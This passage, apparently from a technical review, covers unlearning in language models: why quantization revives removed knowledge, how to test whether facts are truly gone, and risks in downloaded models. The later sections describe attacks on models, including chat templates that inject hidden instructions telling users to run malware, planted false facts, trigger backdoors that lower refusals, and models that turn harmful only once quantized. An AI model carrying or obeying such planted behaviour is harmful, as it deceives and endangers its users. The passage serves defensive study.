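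SURE did worse when combined with gradient ascent and training on the retain set, where the model's score on a truthfulness test dropped from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization. Zhang and colleagues say the results depend heavily on the settings. Their two tables for the novels give different full-precision scores for three of the four protected methods, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

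### Unlearning through an adapter

Four papers from 2026 test other ways to make unlearning survive quantization to 4 bits. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) train a LoRA adapter to do the unlearning, merge it into the 16-bit base weights and quantize the result. They argue that freezing the base weights makes learning rates of 0.0001 or more safe. They also multiply the adapter's product BA by α/r, where r is the adapter's rank (the number of columns in B) and α is a setting the user chooses. A larger α increases the change to each weight.

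Their best result was on the novels, using gradient ascent with matched predictions. At 4 bits, the model scored 0.1 for reproducing the text and 0 on questions about it. It scored 50.3 on the retain set, compared with 44.1 when they trained all the weights instead.

The same method failed on the news articles. At full precision, the model scored 52.3 for reproducing them. At 4 bits it scored 41.7, compared with 46.4 for the original model at 4 bits. The method hadn't removed the articles even before quantization, so quantization didn't cause the failure.

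The comparison with ordinary unlearning is more puzzling. When Abitante and colleagues trained all the weights with gradient ascent and matched predictions, the score for reproducing the novels was 0 at every precision, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' tests it rose from 13.0 to 75.6. None of the other protected methods showed a clear recovery at 4 bits either, yet Abitante and colleagues present these results as an example of the failure that Zhang and colleagues found.

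The two teams may have got different results because they used different settings or models. Abitante and colleagues found no recovery of the removed knowledge even without an adapter, so they can't show that an adapter prevents it. Their results are better evidence that an adapter reduces the damage quantization does to other knowledge. With NPO and training on the retain set, quantization lowered the retain-set score for the novels by 1.6 points with an adapter and 9.9 points without one.

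### Adding a penalty to the training

QUAIL, the method that Mishra and Mehreen propose, adds a penalty to gradient difference. For each text in the forget set, it compares the scores that the unlearned model and the original model give to every possible next token:

$$L_{hinge}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\ 0.5-|z'_k-z_k|\right)$$

Here K is the number of possible tokens, z is the original model's score for a token and z′ is the new model's score. The penalty for a token is 0.3 if the two scores differ by 0.2, and zero if they differ by 0.5 or more.

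Mishra and Mehreen argue that the model can produce these differences only through weight changes large enough to survive rounding. This doesn't follow, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a token's score. They also chose the margin of 0.5 by experiment instead of calculating it from the rounding step.

The results on the news articles are poor. At 4 bits, gradient difference without the penalty scored 24.4 for reproducing the articles, where lower is better. With the penalty, nine of ten settings scored higher, and the other scored 24.2. The setting that Mishra and Mehreen single out as promising scored 35.0, close to the original model's 36.2 at 4 bits. These results contradict the paper's claim that QUAIL preserves forgetting at 4 bits.

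The paper is more useful as an outside check on Zhang and colleagues' result. After gradient difference was used to remove the news articles, quantizing the model to 4 bits raised its score for reproducing the text from 0 to 24.4, close to the rise from 0 to 25.0 that Zhang and colleagues found. This supports their finding, but only for one method and one dataset.

### Making forgetting less sensitive

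Wang and colleagues give another explanation for the failure. They plotted how an unlearned model's loss changes when its weights move slightly in random directions. The loss on the data to be forgotten changed much more sharply than the loss on the data to be retained, so a small disturbance could undo the forgetting while leaving other knowledge mostly intact.

Rounding is not a small disturbance. With a step of 0.05, it moves a weight by 0.0125 on average, about 400 times as far as the average unlearning change that Mishra and Mehreen measured. Wang and colleagues therefore prepare the model for rounding during training:

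1. Their software estimates how sensitive the forget loss and the retain loss are to each weight, using squared gradients. It selects the roughly 0.1 percent of weights that matter most to forgetting compared with retaining.
2. It calculates the forget loss with the matrix rows that contain those weights already rounded, so the model has to forget in spite of the rounding.
3. It updates only the layers whose gradients are large for the forget set and comparatively small for the retain set.

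On the news articles, they compared this with SURE, using gradient ascent with matched predictions. At 4 bits, their model scored slightly worse than SURE for reproducing the articles (22.2 against 19.3) but better on the retain set (38.9 against 32.5). Their method also reduced the recovery of the removed knowledge after GPTQ and AWQ, though by less than after simple rounding.

Wang and colleagues' scores for the older methods and for SURE on the novels match Zhang and colleagues' exactly, so these comparisons are not a second test of the original finding.

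### KUDA at 4 bits

Fang and colleagues also quantized models they had unlearned with KUDA, which changes one feed-forward matrix in each of a few chosen layers. At 4 bits, the score for reproducing the text of the novels rose only from 0.05 to 1.56. The retain-set score fell from 62.0 to 48.0, but Zhang and colleagues' original model lost a similar amount, so ordinary rounding damage could explain most of the drop.

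The result was less reassuring on a test of whether the novels had been in the training data. A model retrained without the novels would score 0 on this test. Compressing the model to 4 bits raised KUDA's score from 16.6 to 28.7, about half the original model's 56.7.

KUDA's removal also survived quantization on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. After unlearning, Qwen3-8B answered 27.1 percent of the questions correctly in full precision and 25.6 percent at 4 bits, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 68.9 to 65.1. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell further, from 60.6 to 52.9. Fang and colleagues did not quantize models unlearned with the rival methods, so these tests don't show whether KUDA's removal survives quantization better.

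The next table compares the remedies on the novels at 4 bits. QUAIL is missing because Mishra and Mehreen give no results for the novels. The first column of scores is for reproducing the text, and the other two are for answering questions.

| Model | Text of the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
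| Gradient ascent, matching predictions | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| The same with SURE | 16.4 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| The same through a merged adapter | 0.1 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| The same with Wang and colleagues' method | 0.0 | 13.3 | 40.0 |
| KUDA | 1.6 | 16.7 | 48.0 |

The scores in the adapter's row are for Llama 2 7B, whereas Wang et al. and Fang et al. used ICLM-7B for the novels. Lower scores in the first two columns aren't always better. A model that never read the novels can still answer some questions about them, so a score of 0 suggests that the method removed too much.

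KUDA had the best balance among the methods tested on ICLM-7B, and the merged adapter did well on the model it was tested on. But each remedy's scores come from the team that proposed it, so anyone who uses one should repeat the tests on their own model.

### When the base model is already at 4 bits

These experiments merged or changed 16-bit weights and then quantized them. Many users start with a 4-bit file instead. Merging is harder there because every weight already has one of the allowed values, so it lies exactly halfway between two rounding boundaries.

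In the earlier example, a weight stored as 0.10 has rounding boundaries at 0.075 and 0.125. If an adapter adds 0.02, the result is 0.12, which rounds back to 0.10. If the scale stays the same, every change smaller than half a step disappears. With 16-bit weights, by contrast, some small changes survive because the original weight is near a boundary.

The user can avoid this by keeping the adapter separate. The device then adds the output of the 16-bit adapter to the output of the 4-bit base, so the adapter isn't rounded to 4 bits. It's best to train the adapter on the same 4-bit base that will run on the device, so that the training takes the base's rounding errors into account.

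Unloading the adapter restores the old model, so keeping it separate suits the translator if she only wants her own assistant to stop mentioning someone, but not if she plans to sell the laptop. The removal would also fail if an app update stopped loading the adapter. Abitante and colleagues always merged their adapters, so their results don't show how well a separate one works.

To get a single file without the old knowledge, she should merge the adapter into a 16-bit copy of the base model, if the provider offers one, and quantize the result once. Abitante and colleagues used this order. If she trained the adapter on the 4-bit base, she should test it on the 16-bit base before quantizing, because the adapter may have learned to compensate for rounding errors that the 16-bit base doesn't have.

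A provider can instead do the unlearning on a server and test the compressed model before sending it to devices. This gives the provider the widest choice of methods and enough memory to change the 16-bit weights directly. A user could also rent a server, but she would have to upload the private texts she wants the model to forget.

If a provider uses unlearning to remove knowledge from a model on its server and then releases the 16-bit weights, someone else can compress them by quantization and bring the knowledge back without meaning to.

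| Choice | What can be lost | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the adapter separate | The whole removal, if the app doesn't load the adapter | The model answers exactly as it did before |
| Merge and re-quantize | Changes too small to survive, and some general ability | Forget-set scores return towards those of the 4-bit original, or retain-set scores fall |
| Unlearn on a server before export | The removal in any compressed version that nobody tested | The 16-bit model passes the tests and a 4-bit version fails |

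For a user with a 4-bit model, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Test the original 4-bit file on questions about the forget set and the retain set, and save the answers. A 16-bit baseline would be misleading, because some of the difference in scores would come from rounding instead of unlearning.
2. Train the adapter with the 4-bit base loaded, then repeat the tests with the adapter switched on. If the model still gives the unwanted information, fix the unlearning before thinking about compression.
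3. If the adapter will stay separate, test it in the app that will use it, after a restart. Then switch it off and run the tests once more. The old answers should come back, which confirms that the tests can detect them.
4. If the adapter will be merged, merge it into the 16-bit weights, quantize the result with the same software and settings as the original, and compare the two 4-bit files. If all the stored weights and scales are the same, the removal has disappeared. If some differ, it may still have failed, so the comparison can't replace the tests.
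5. Run the same tests on the finished file, on the device itself. Include reworded questions and a little further training, since either can reveal knowledge that the first questions miss.
6. If the unwanted answers have returned, train again with a higher learning rate or a larger α on fewer layers, and check the retain set carefully for damage.

If that fails too, the user can store the model at 8 bits per weight. A model with 3 billion weights then takes up about 3 GB, instead of 1.5 GB at 4 bits.

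An option that needs less storage is to keep only the changed matrices at 16 bits, if the device's software supports mixed precision. Four feed-forward matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, the kind that KUDA changes, contain about 235 million weights. Storing them at 16 bits instead of 4 would add about 0.35 GB to the file. This should help the removal survive compression because the changed weights keep their precision, although rounding in the other layers could still affect the result.

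The same model often comes in several compressed versions, so the final test has to use the exact file that will run. With a largest weight of 0.4, the rounding step at 3 bits is 0.1, twice as large as at 4 bits, so a removal that survives in the 4-bit version may fail in the 3-bit one. An attacker can also exploit the differences between versions by making a model that behaves well until someone compresses it. If the device converts the model again during installation, the user should run the tests after that conversion.

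## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A model may stop giving Marta Lind's address because unlearning has removed it from the weights. Or the address may only be suppressed, meaning the weights still contain it but the model doesn't give it when asked. Suppressed knowledge can return after compression or a little more training, an effect researchers call relearning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the fact is really gone, the weights after unlearning don't depend on which year was right, apart from the randomness of training. With Y for the right answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning procedure, they write this as

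$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate it for a real model, so testers look for signs that the information is still there. A leak proves that it is, but no number of passed tests proves that it isn't.

A model can still hold suppressed knowledge even if it answers every test question as though the knowledge were gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, so a tester could hardly have distinguished them by asking questions. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model with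 random weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

### A sequence of local tests

A user or reviewer can run all of these tests on the device. They should test the exact compressed file that will be in service and start with the shortest tests, because if the model reveals the address in reply to a simple question, the longer tests are unnecessary.

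| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass can't show | Time on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | The model doesn't give the fact in ordinary use | Whether another wording brings it back | 3 minutes for 50 questions |
| Rewordings and other languages | The removal covers more than the wording in the forget set | Whether an untried wording works | 15 minutes for 300 questions |
| Text continuation | The model can't recite the text from its opening | Whether it can state the same facts in other words | 10 minutes for 40 passages |
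| Related facts | The clues tested don't lead to the answer | Whether other clues do | 3 minutes for 50 questions, plus an hour or more to write them |
| Membership inference | The model doesn't treat the texts as noticeably familiar | Whether it knows the facts in them | 7 minutes for 80 texts |
| Brief retraining | This training doesn't bring the fact back | Whether longer or different training would | A few minutes to 14 hours |

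These are estimates for a model with 3 billion weights that takes about three seconds to give a short answer. The membership inference time comes from Song and Tang's measurements on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, and the retraining times come from measurements by Geyko and colleagues on an iPhone 17 Pro.

The tester should also run the question tests on the original model. If that model gives the address in reply to only 2 percent of the questions, there is a 36 percent chance that 50 questions in a row will fail to produce the address, even without any unlearning. The tester needs questions that the original model usually answers with the address.

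### Asking in enough ways

The tester should ask each question several times with the app's normal settings. Chat software usually picks each token partly at random, but *Leak@k* (2025) points out that most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. An address that doesn't appear under greedy decoding can still appear in one of twenty randomly sampled answers. Once the model happens to produce the first sensitive token, the ones that follow become more probable, so producing the right first digit of a house number can lead it to produce the rest.

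The tester should vary the task as well as the wording, for example by asking the model to fill in a delivery label for Lind, to say whether "Marta Lind lives at 14 Hill Street" is true, or to answer in Norwegian. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies in which unlearned models leaked information when researchers rephrased questions, translated them or added jailbreak prompts (instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards).

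Suppose none of 50 questions reveals the address. The true leak rate p could still be above zero, because a model that leaks occasionally may not do so in a small test. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 50 this gives 5.8 percent, and for n = 300 it gives 1.0 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives almost the same answer.

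A leak rate of 1 percent is still high if someone can keep asking. If the attempts are independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting the address. Nobody can limit the number of attempts on a downloaded model.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are a random sample of those people might ask, which isn't true if the person who did the unlearning writes them. She will probably think of the same wordings she used in the forget set, so her test covers the cases in which the removal is most likely to work. If she adjusts the unlearning until the model passes every question, the clean result is even weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Someone who hasn't seen the forget set should write the final questions, and the person doing the unlearning should run them only once, after she has finished adjusting. Fifty slight variations on one sentence also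 provide much less evidence than fifty different approaches.

### Continuing a text and inferring a fact

Zhang and colleagues tested text continuation on the Harry Potter novels, comparing the model's output with the original using ROUGE, a standard measure of how much two texts have in common. Someone checking for one address can look for the street and number in the output. This test matters most when the concern is copying, because a model that can't reproduce a page may still retain knowledge of the plot.

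Related facts can reveal a removed fact, just as they can after an edit. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about a fictitious woman, Camila Flores, and her child, Wyatt Ross. If the fact that Wyatt is her child is removed from a model, but the model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can infer the removed fact.

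Researchers trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then used four unlearning methods to remove one relationship at a time. To count as fully successful, a method also had to remove enough other facts that the target relationship could not be inferred from the rest using 48 rules about families. The methods removed the target without much damage, but they either left enough related facts to infer it or removed more than 20 percent of the facts that should have stayed.

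To test this with a real person, the tester lists facts that would narrow down the answer and asks the model for each one. There may be many routes for deducing the answer from other facts. For more than half of the family facts, Wu and colleagues' software found 6 to 17 different minimal sets of facts, each of which would block every route if removed.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a way to estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. One common version, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the k percent of tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. For a text of 20 tokens with k set at 10, the score is the average for the two least likely tokens. Texts from the training data tend to score higher because they contain fewer tokens with very low probability.

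The tester calculates this score for the forget set and for similar texts that can't have been in the model's training data, such as articles published after its release. The result is usually an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen forget text scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison text. An AUC of 50 percent means the scores don't separate the two groups. An AUC well above 50 percent suggests the model still retains traces of the forget texts, while one well below 50 percent suggests unlearning has made them unusually improbable, which can reveal what someone tried to remove.

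Zhang and colleagues compare the AUC with that of a model retrained without the forget set. This is the better baseline because two sets of texts can differ in style or date, but it requires retraining a base model, which a user can't do.

The test can also give a badly wrong measure of what a model knows. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent at a high learning rate to carry out 100 removal requests in a row on Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights. The model's accuracy fell to zero, even on the retain set. After they trained it on the forget set, its accuracy there reached only 2.1 percent, but the AUC rose from 26.1 to 74.5, above the original model's 70.8. Xu and colleagues explain that the probabilities of the forget texts can recover faster than those of the retained texts, which widens the gap between the two even when the model remains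 useless.

Membership inference also tests only for a particular text, as Deeb and Roger note, while most people want to find out whether the model still contains a fact. A model may no longer show signs of training on the web page that listed Lind's address and still be able to produce the address because it appeared in another source.

### Retraining on purpose

The most demanding test is to briefly train a copy of the unlearned model on other facts of the same kind as the address, then ask for the address again. Training it on the address itself would be a poor test, because the model could just relearn it.

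For example, the tester can write 40 questions and answers about the addresses of invented people, train an adapter on them in three passes, and ask for Lind's address after each pass. If the model gives her exact street and number, the information must have been in the weights, because none of the training texts contained it. At 50 tokens per question and answer, the three passes total 6,000 tokens and take about a minute on an iPhone 17 Pro. The tester needs to repeat the training at several learning rates, because a rate that is too low may leave the knowledge hidden and one that is too high may damage the model. Running the same training on the original model helps to distinguish these cases. If the original also loses the address, the training does too much damage to be a fair test.

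It matters whether later training uses the same sentence form as the test. Yoon and colleagues used a standard set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and made Llama 2 7B forget ten of the authors. They then tried two kinds of harmless training to see whether the forgotten authors' full names would return. One used other questions about those authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, as the test did, but of different authors.

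Training on the questions with the same form recovered more names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the forgotten authors recovered no names, even though the questions contained them. Training on the questions about other authors recovered the missing names within a few updates. With SCRUB, another unlearning method, recovery was complete.

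An earlier benchmark study had concluded that removed knowledge comes back because the new training text covers a related topic. Yoon and colleagues found that the related texts had simply received more training steps. When they gave every set of texts the same number of steps and recorded the highest score at any point, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text revived Harry Potter trivia about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter did. A phone that keeps training its model on the user's messages could therefore bring back removed knowledge by accident, so its owner should repeat the tests after such updates.

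Yoon and colleagues also suggest rewriting the forget set in many different sentence forms before unlearning, which reduces how much of the removed knowledge harmless training brings back. This adds little computation on a device, though the user still has to write or generate the rewordings.

### What relearning studies have found

Deeb and Roger's 2024 study set the pattern for later ones. They trained Llama 3 8B to forget the answers to five groups of 157 multiple-choice questions, retrained it on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. The facts were nearly independent of each other, such as the years of different events, so learning some of them shouldn't help with the rest. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and up to six passes over the data, and reported the best result.

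For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the fifth group returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained knowledge to 25 percent, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten facts.

The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on the birth years of invented people and then removed that information. After retraining, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2 percent after the same retraining, so 35 percent may be little better than guessing. This is encouraging for someone who wants to remove some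 of the private data they fine-tuned a model on, but it comes from a single dataset.

This test is slow on a phone. If each of the 628 training questions has 100 tokens, training an adapter on an iPhone 17 Pro for six passes at six learning rates would take about seven hours. Repeating the test with a different group held out, as Deeb and Roger did, would double the time. Even then, a method that hid each fact separately could pass, because recovering some facts wouldn't reveal the others.

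Xu and colleagues extended this work to unlearning requests that arrive one after another. They used scientific abstracts and computer code, and tested relearning by training on the forget set. For a single request, gradient ascent with matched predictions lowered accuracy on the forget set only from 78.9 percent to between 66 and 71 percent. The later recovery to about 77 percent was therefore small, which weakens their single-request result.

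The results for 100 successive requests are much stronger. These are the figures for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, which originally scored 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning → after relearning | Retain set, after unlearning → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
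| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |

Training on the forget set could have retaught the model that material, but it can't easily explain why accuracy on the retain set also returned. Most of that ability must still have been in the model's weights. Only the highest learning rate prevented recovery, because it destroyed the model.

Xu and colleagues did find one case that looked like lasting, targeted removal. They used WAGLE, a method that changes only the most influential weights. It reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 37.8 percent, and relearning raised it only to 46.9 percent. But they relearned on retained data in this case, whereas in their main experiments they used a tenth of the forget set, which was enough to restore performance. Unlearning had also shifted the model's activations about as much as in another case, where the model recovered fully after training on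 the forget set. The weaker relearning data could therefore explain much of the difference in recovery. The removal also lowered accuracy on the retain set by almost ten percentage points.

Other recent work also found that the usual methods are easy to reverse. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained unlearned Llama 2 models on the forgotten questions about fictitious authors. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know" quickly recovered the answers. The paper's method slowed the recovery, but a model retrained without the forget set was the most resistant.

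*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that further training easily reverses existing unlearning methods because they make most of their changes along the few dominant directions in which a model's activations vary most. The paper's method changes the smaller components instead, and the paper reports that less of the hazardous knowledge returns.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models other than language models, uses a better control than most of these studies. It gives the same extra training to an unlearned model and to one retrained without the forgotten facts, so any difference between them comes from what unlearning left behind. A user could run this control only for a small adapter.

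### Distilling the unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues found that if the teacher is an unlearned model and the student starts from random weights, the student picks up the teacher's remaining abilities but not its suppressed knowledge. The student then resists relearning much better than the teacher does, in some cases almost as well as a model that was never trained on the unwanted data.

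Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{student}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{unlearned}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. The student then learns to imitate the undamaged model. A larger α makes relearning harder but requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as full retraining on filtered data did, while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

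Those results come from the small models. With Gemma 2 2B, UNDO also made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but it lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88 percent on average. Some other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues think they trained the student too briefly, using text equal to only 0.015 percent of the original training data.

A phone can't run this method because it retrains every weight, which takes about 32 GB of memory for a model with 2 billion weights, too much even for a 24 GB graphics card. The 100-million-weight models would need only 1.6 GB, but they are too small to make useful assistants. The method suits providers better because many already distil large models into smaller ones, and they could make the large model unlearn the unwanted knowledge first with little extra computation.

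### Checking for side effects

A model can pass every test for forgetting because it has become worse at everything, so the tester also has to compare it with the original model on material that the removal should not have affected.

A few hundred multiple-choice questions can reveal serious damage to a model's general ability, but not a small decline. Deeb and Roger calculate a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points for 314 answers. Comparing the answers to each question before and after removal is more sensitive than comparing total scores. If 12 answers change from right to wrong and only 2 change from wrong to right, random variation would produce a split at least this uneven about 1 percent of the time.

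The tester should check neighbouring facts with separate questions about the same kinds of people and places as those in the retain set. These questions should leave out anything from the retain set itself, because the model was trained directly to keep those answers.

To check fluency, the tester can read about twenty longer answers and look for repetition, broken sentences and sudden changes of language. Some prompts should mention the removed subject. Fang and colleagues say that existing methods often make models give random or incoherent answers. If a model writes nonsense only when someone mentions Marta Lind, that pattern shows that someone tried to remove knowledge about her.

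Finally, the tester should check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, even if the unlearning had nothing to do with safety. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour. The tester can give the original and changed models 50 harmful requests that the original refuses, and 50 harmless ones that sound similar, because unlearning can also make a model refuse too much. Even if the changed model refuses all 50 harmful requests, it could still answer up to 6 percent of similar ones.

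## Installing changes made by others and keeping a way back

Most people who run a modified model didn't modify it themselves. They download an adapter, an edited model or a 4-bit copy from a model hub, a website where people share models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Unlike someone who trains her own adapter, a person who downloads one has only the uploader's description to tell her which texts went into it. The file may also do more than change the model's answers.

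### Code that runs when the model loads

Some model files are partly programs. The most common kind is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, which PyTorch's older .bin and .pt files use. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so loading the file can start a program before the user types a prompt.

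In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026 and recorded what each one made the computer do. They found 41 malicious models. One was presented as a LoRA adapter. When loaded, it read the computer's list of user accounts, collected its environment variables, which often include passwords for online services, and sent the results to outside servers. Another was described as a Qwen2 model with about 300 MB of weights, but its file was only 10 kB. It opened a connection that let a stranger type commands on the computer. It had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case found it.

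Ali and Case describe only these two as real-world malware, so some of the others may be researchers' demonstrations. But their tool probably missed some malicious models, since it caught only five of the eight that other scanners found in a sample of 10,000.

Those other scanners look for suspicious instructions without running the file. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its own checks, caught 56 percent of the 41 malicious models, and three others caught 29, 80 and 93 percent. False alarms are also common. The scanners flagged 565 models in the sample of 10,000 to find those eight.

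Choosing a format that can't contain code is more reliable. Safetensors files store only the weights and a simple description of them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the format has passed independent security audits. GGUF, the usual format for compressed models on personal computers, had no known way to run code on loading when *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 formats.

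Neither format protects against scripts stored next to the weights. Some models need their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user turns on an option called "trust remote code". *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 1.74 percent of Hugging Face repositories (36,697 of 2.1 million), which are the folders in which uploaders publish models.

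GGUF files also contain a chat template, a small script that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. It can't run programs on the computer, but it can add instructions that the user never sees. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, the template added an instruction to begin each answer with a command for the user to run. The command started a remote-control program hidden in the model file. The uploader changed both templates days after publishing the files, so someone who checked the first version would have missed the attack.

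The count comes only from Düzgün, who also promotes his own scanner. Safetensors models have chat templates too, usually in a separate file, so users should read the template whatever the model's format.

### False facts and hidden triggers

A file that contains no code can still have harmful weights. Someone could use the methods from "Changing a single fact" to plant a false statement in a model, such as a wrong dose for a medicine, and publish the result as an improved version. General tests would probably miss it, since a single ROME edit hardly affects answers about similar subjects. A user can find the false statement by asking about it, but she would have to guess the subject.

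A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find because the harmful behaviour appears only when the conversation contains a particular word, phrase or topic. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) tests a backdoor that makes a model less likely to refuse. On Mistral and Gemma models, the backdoor worked at or near 100 percent of the time under almost all of the four defences tested, which included rewording the text and quantizing the model.

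Asking more questions doesn't help much. The earlier formula for a leak rate applies only if the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, but an attacker can choose a trigger that almost nobody would use by chance. If the trigger is a particular pair of words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 400 million possibilities. A test with a million random pairs would have a 0.25 percent chance of including the right one.

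### Behaviour that appears after quantization

Quantization can accidentally undo unlearning. An attacker can also exploit the rounding it involves by publishing a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone compresses it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) gives an early example, a model that wrote secure code 82.6 percent of the time at full precision but less than 3 percent after 8-bit quantization.

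*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested three such attacks on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, about the size that runs on a phone. The table shows the range of results across the models and attacks.

| Behaviour | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 0–15% | 78–92% |
| Inserts content chosen by the attacker | 0–1% | 16–99% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0–3% | 11–100% |

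Volunteers often download a new model, convert it to GGUF and upload the smaller copies for others. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attack can survive this conversion even when the volunteer is honest. They tested three models and nine types of GGUF quantization, and found that quantization raised the rate at which a model inserted the attacker's content by 85 percentage points.

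A user can reveal attacks like these by running the same prompts on the full-precision model and the compressed copy, then looking for new refusals, links or brand names, or for harmful requests that only the compressed copy answers. If the compressed copy answers 78 percent of harmful requests, the lowest rate in the table, the chance that it would refuse all ten in a set that the full-precision model refuses is less than one in a million. Inserted content can be rarer. If it appears in 16 percent of responses, a test of 20 ordinary prompts would miss it about 3 percent of the time.

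The comparison can fail if the attack also needs a trigger. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a backdoor in Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can use other software as tools. When a tool's output contained the trigger, the quantized model misbehaved in all 30 runs. It never did so in 30 runs without the trigger, and neither did the full-precision model.

Seo and colleagues also offer repair software, which measures how quantization changes the output of each part of the model on ordinary text, then builds a small adapter that reverses the largest changes. With the strongest form of the repair, the three larger models answered fewer than 4 percent of harmful requests. A smaller form adds only about 3.2 percent to memory use. Both need the full-precision weights, so someone who has downloaded only a GGUF file can't use them.

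### What names, download counts and descriptions are worth

In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and told users to run a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours.

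HiddenLayer, the security company that found the fake, said these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The download count is poor evidence of the model's popularity and doesn't show how many people the malware reached. Even an honest count on Hugging Face covered only the previous 30 days, according to Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli's *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024).

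A genuine account name is better evidence, but attackers can take over accounts. Zhao and colleagues describe how they can do this by using leaked login tokens or by registering names that respected organisations have abandoned.

Many uploaders also say little about their models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a third had no model card, the page that describes a model. Of the cards that did exist, half had fewer than about 240 words. Cards also tend to get shorter, and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text, as people fine-tune one another's models. People who download a modified model may therefore learn less about it than they would about the original.

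Unsafe formats remain common, although their share has probably fallen. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate that 80 percent of open models used pickle in 2023. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 percent of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 21 percent offered nothing else. A repository with a safe file may still contain an unsafe one. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) reports that 98.7 percent of repositories kept their old PyTorch files after Hugging Face's tool converted them to safetensors.

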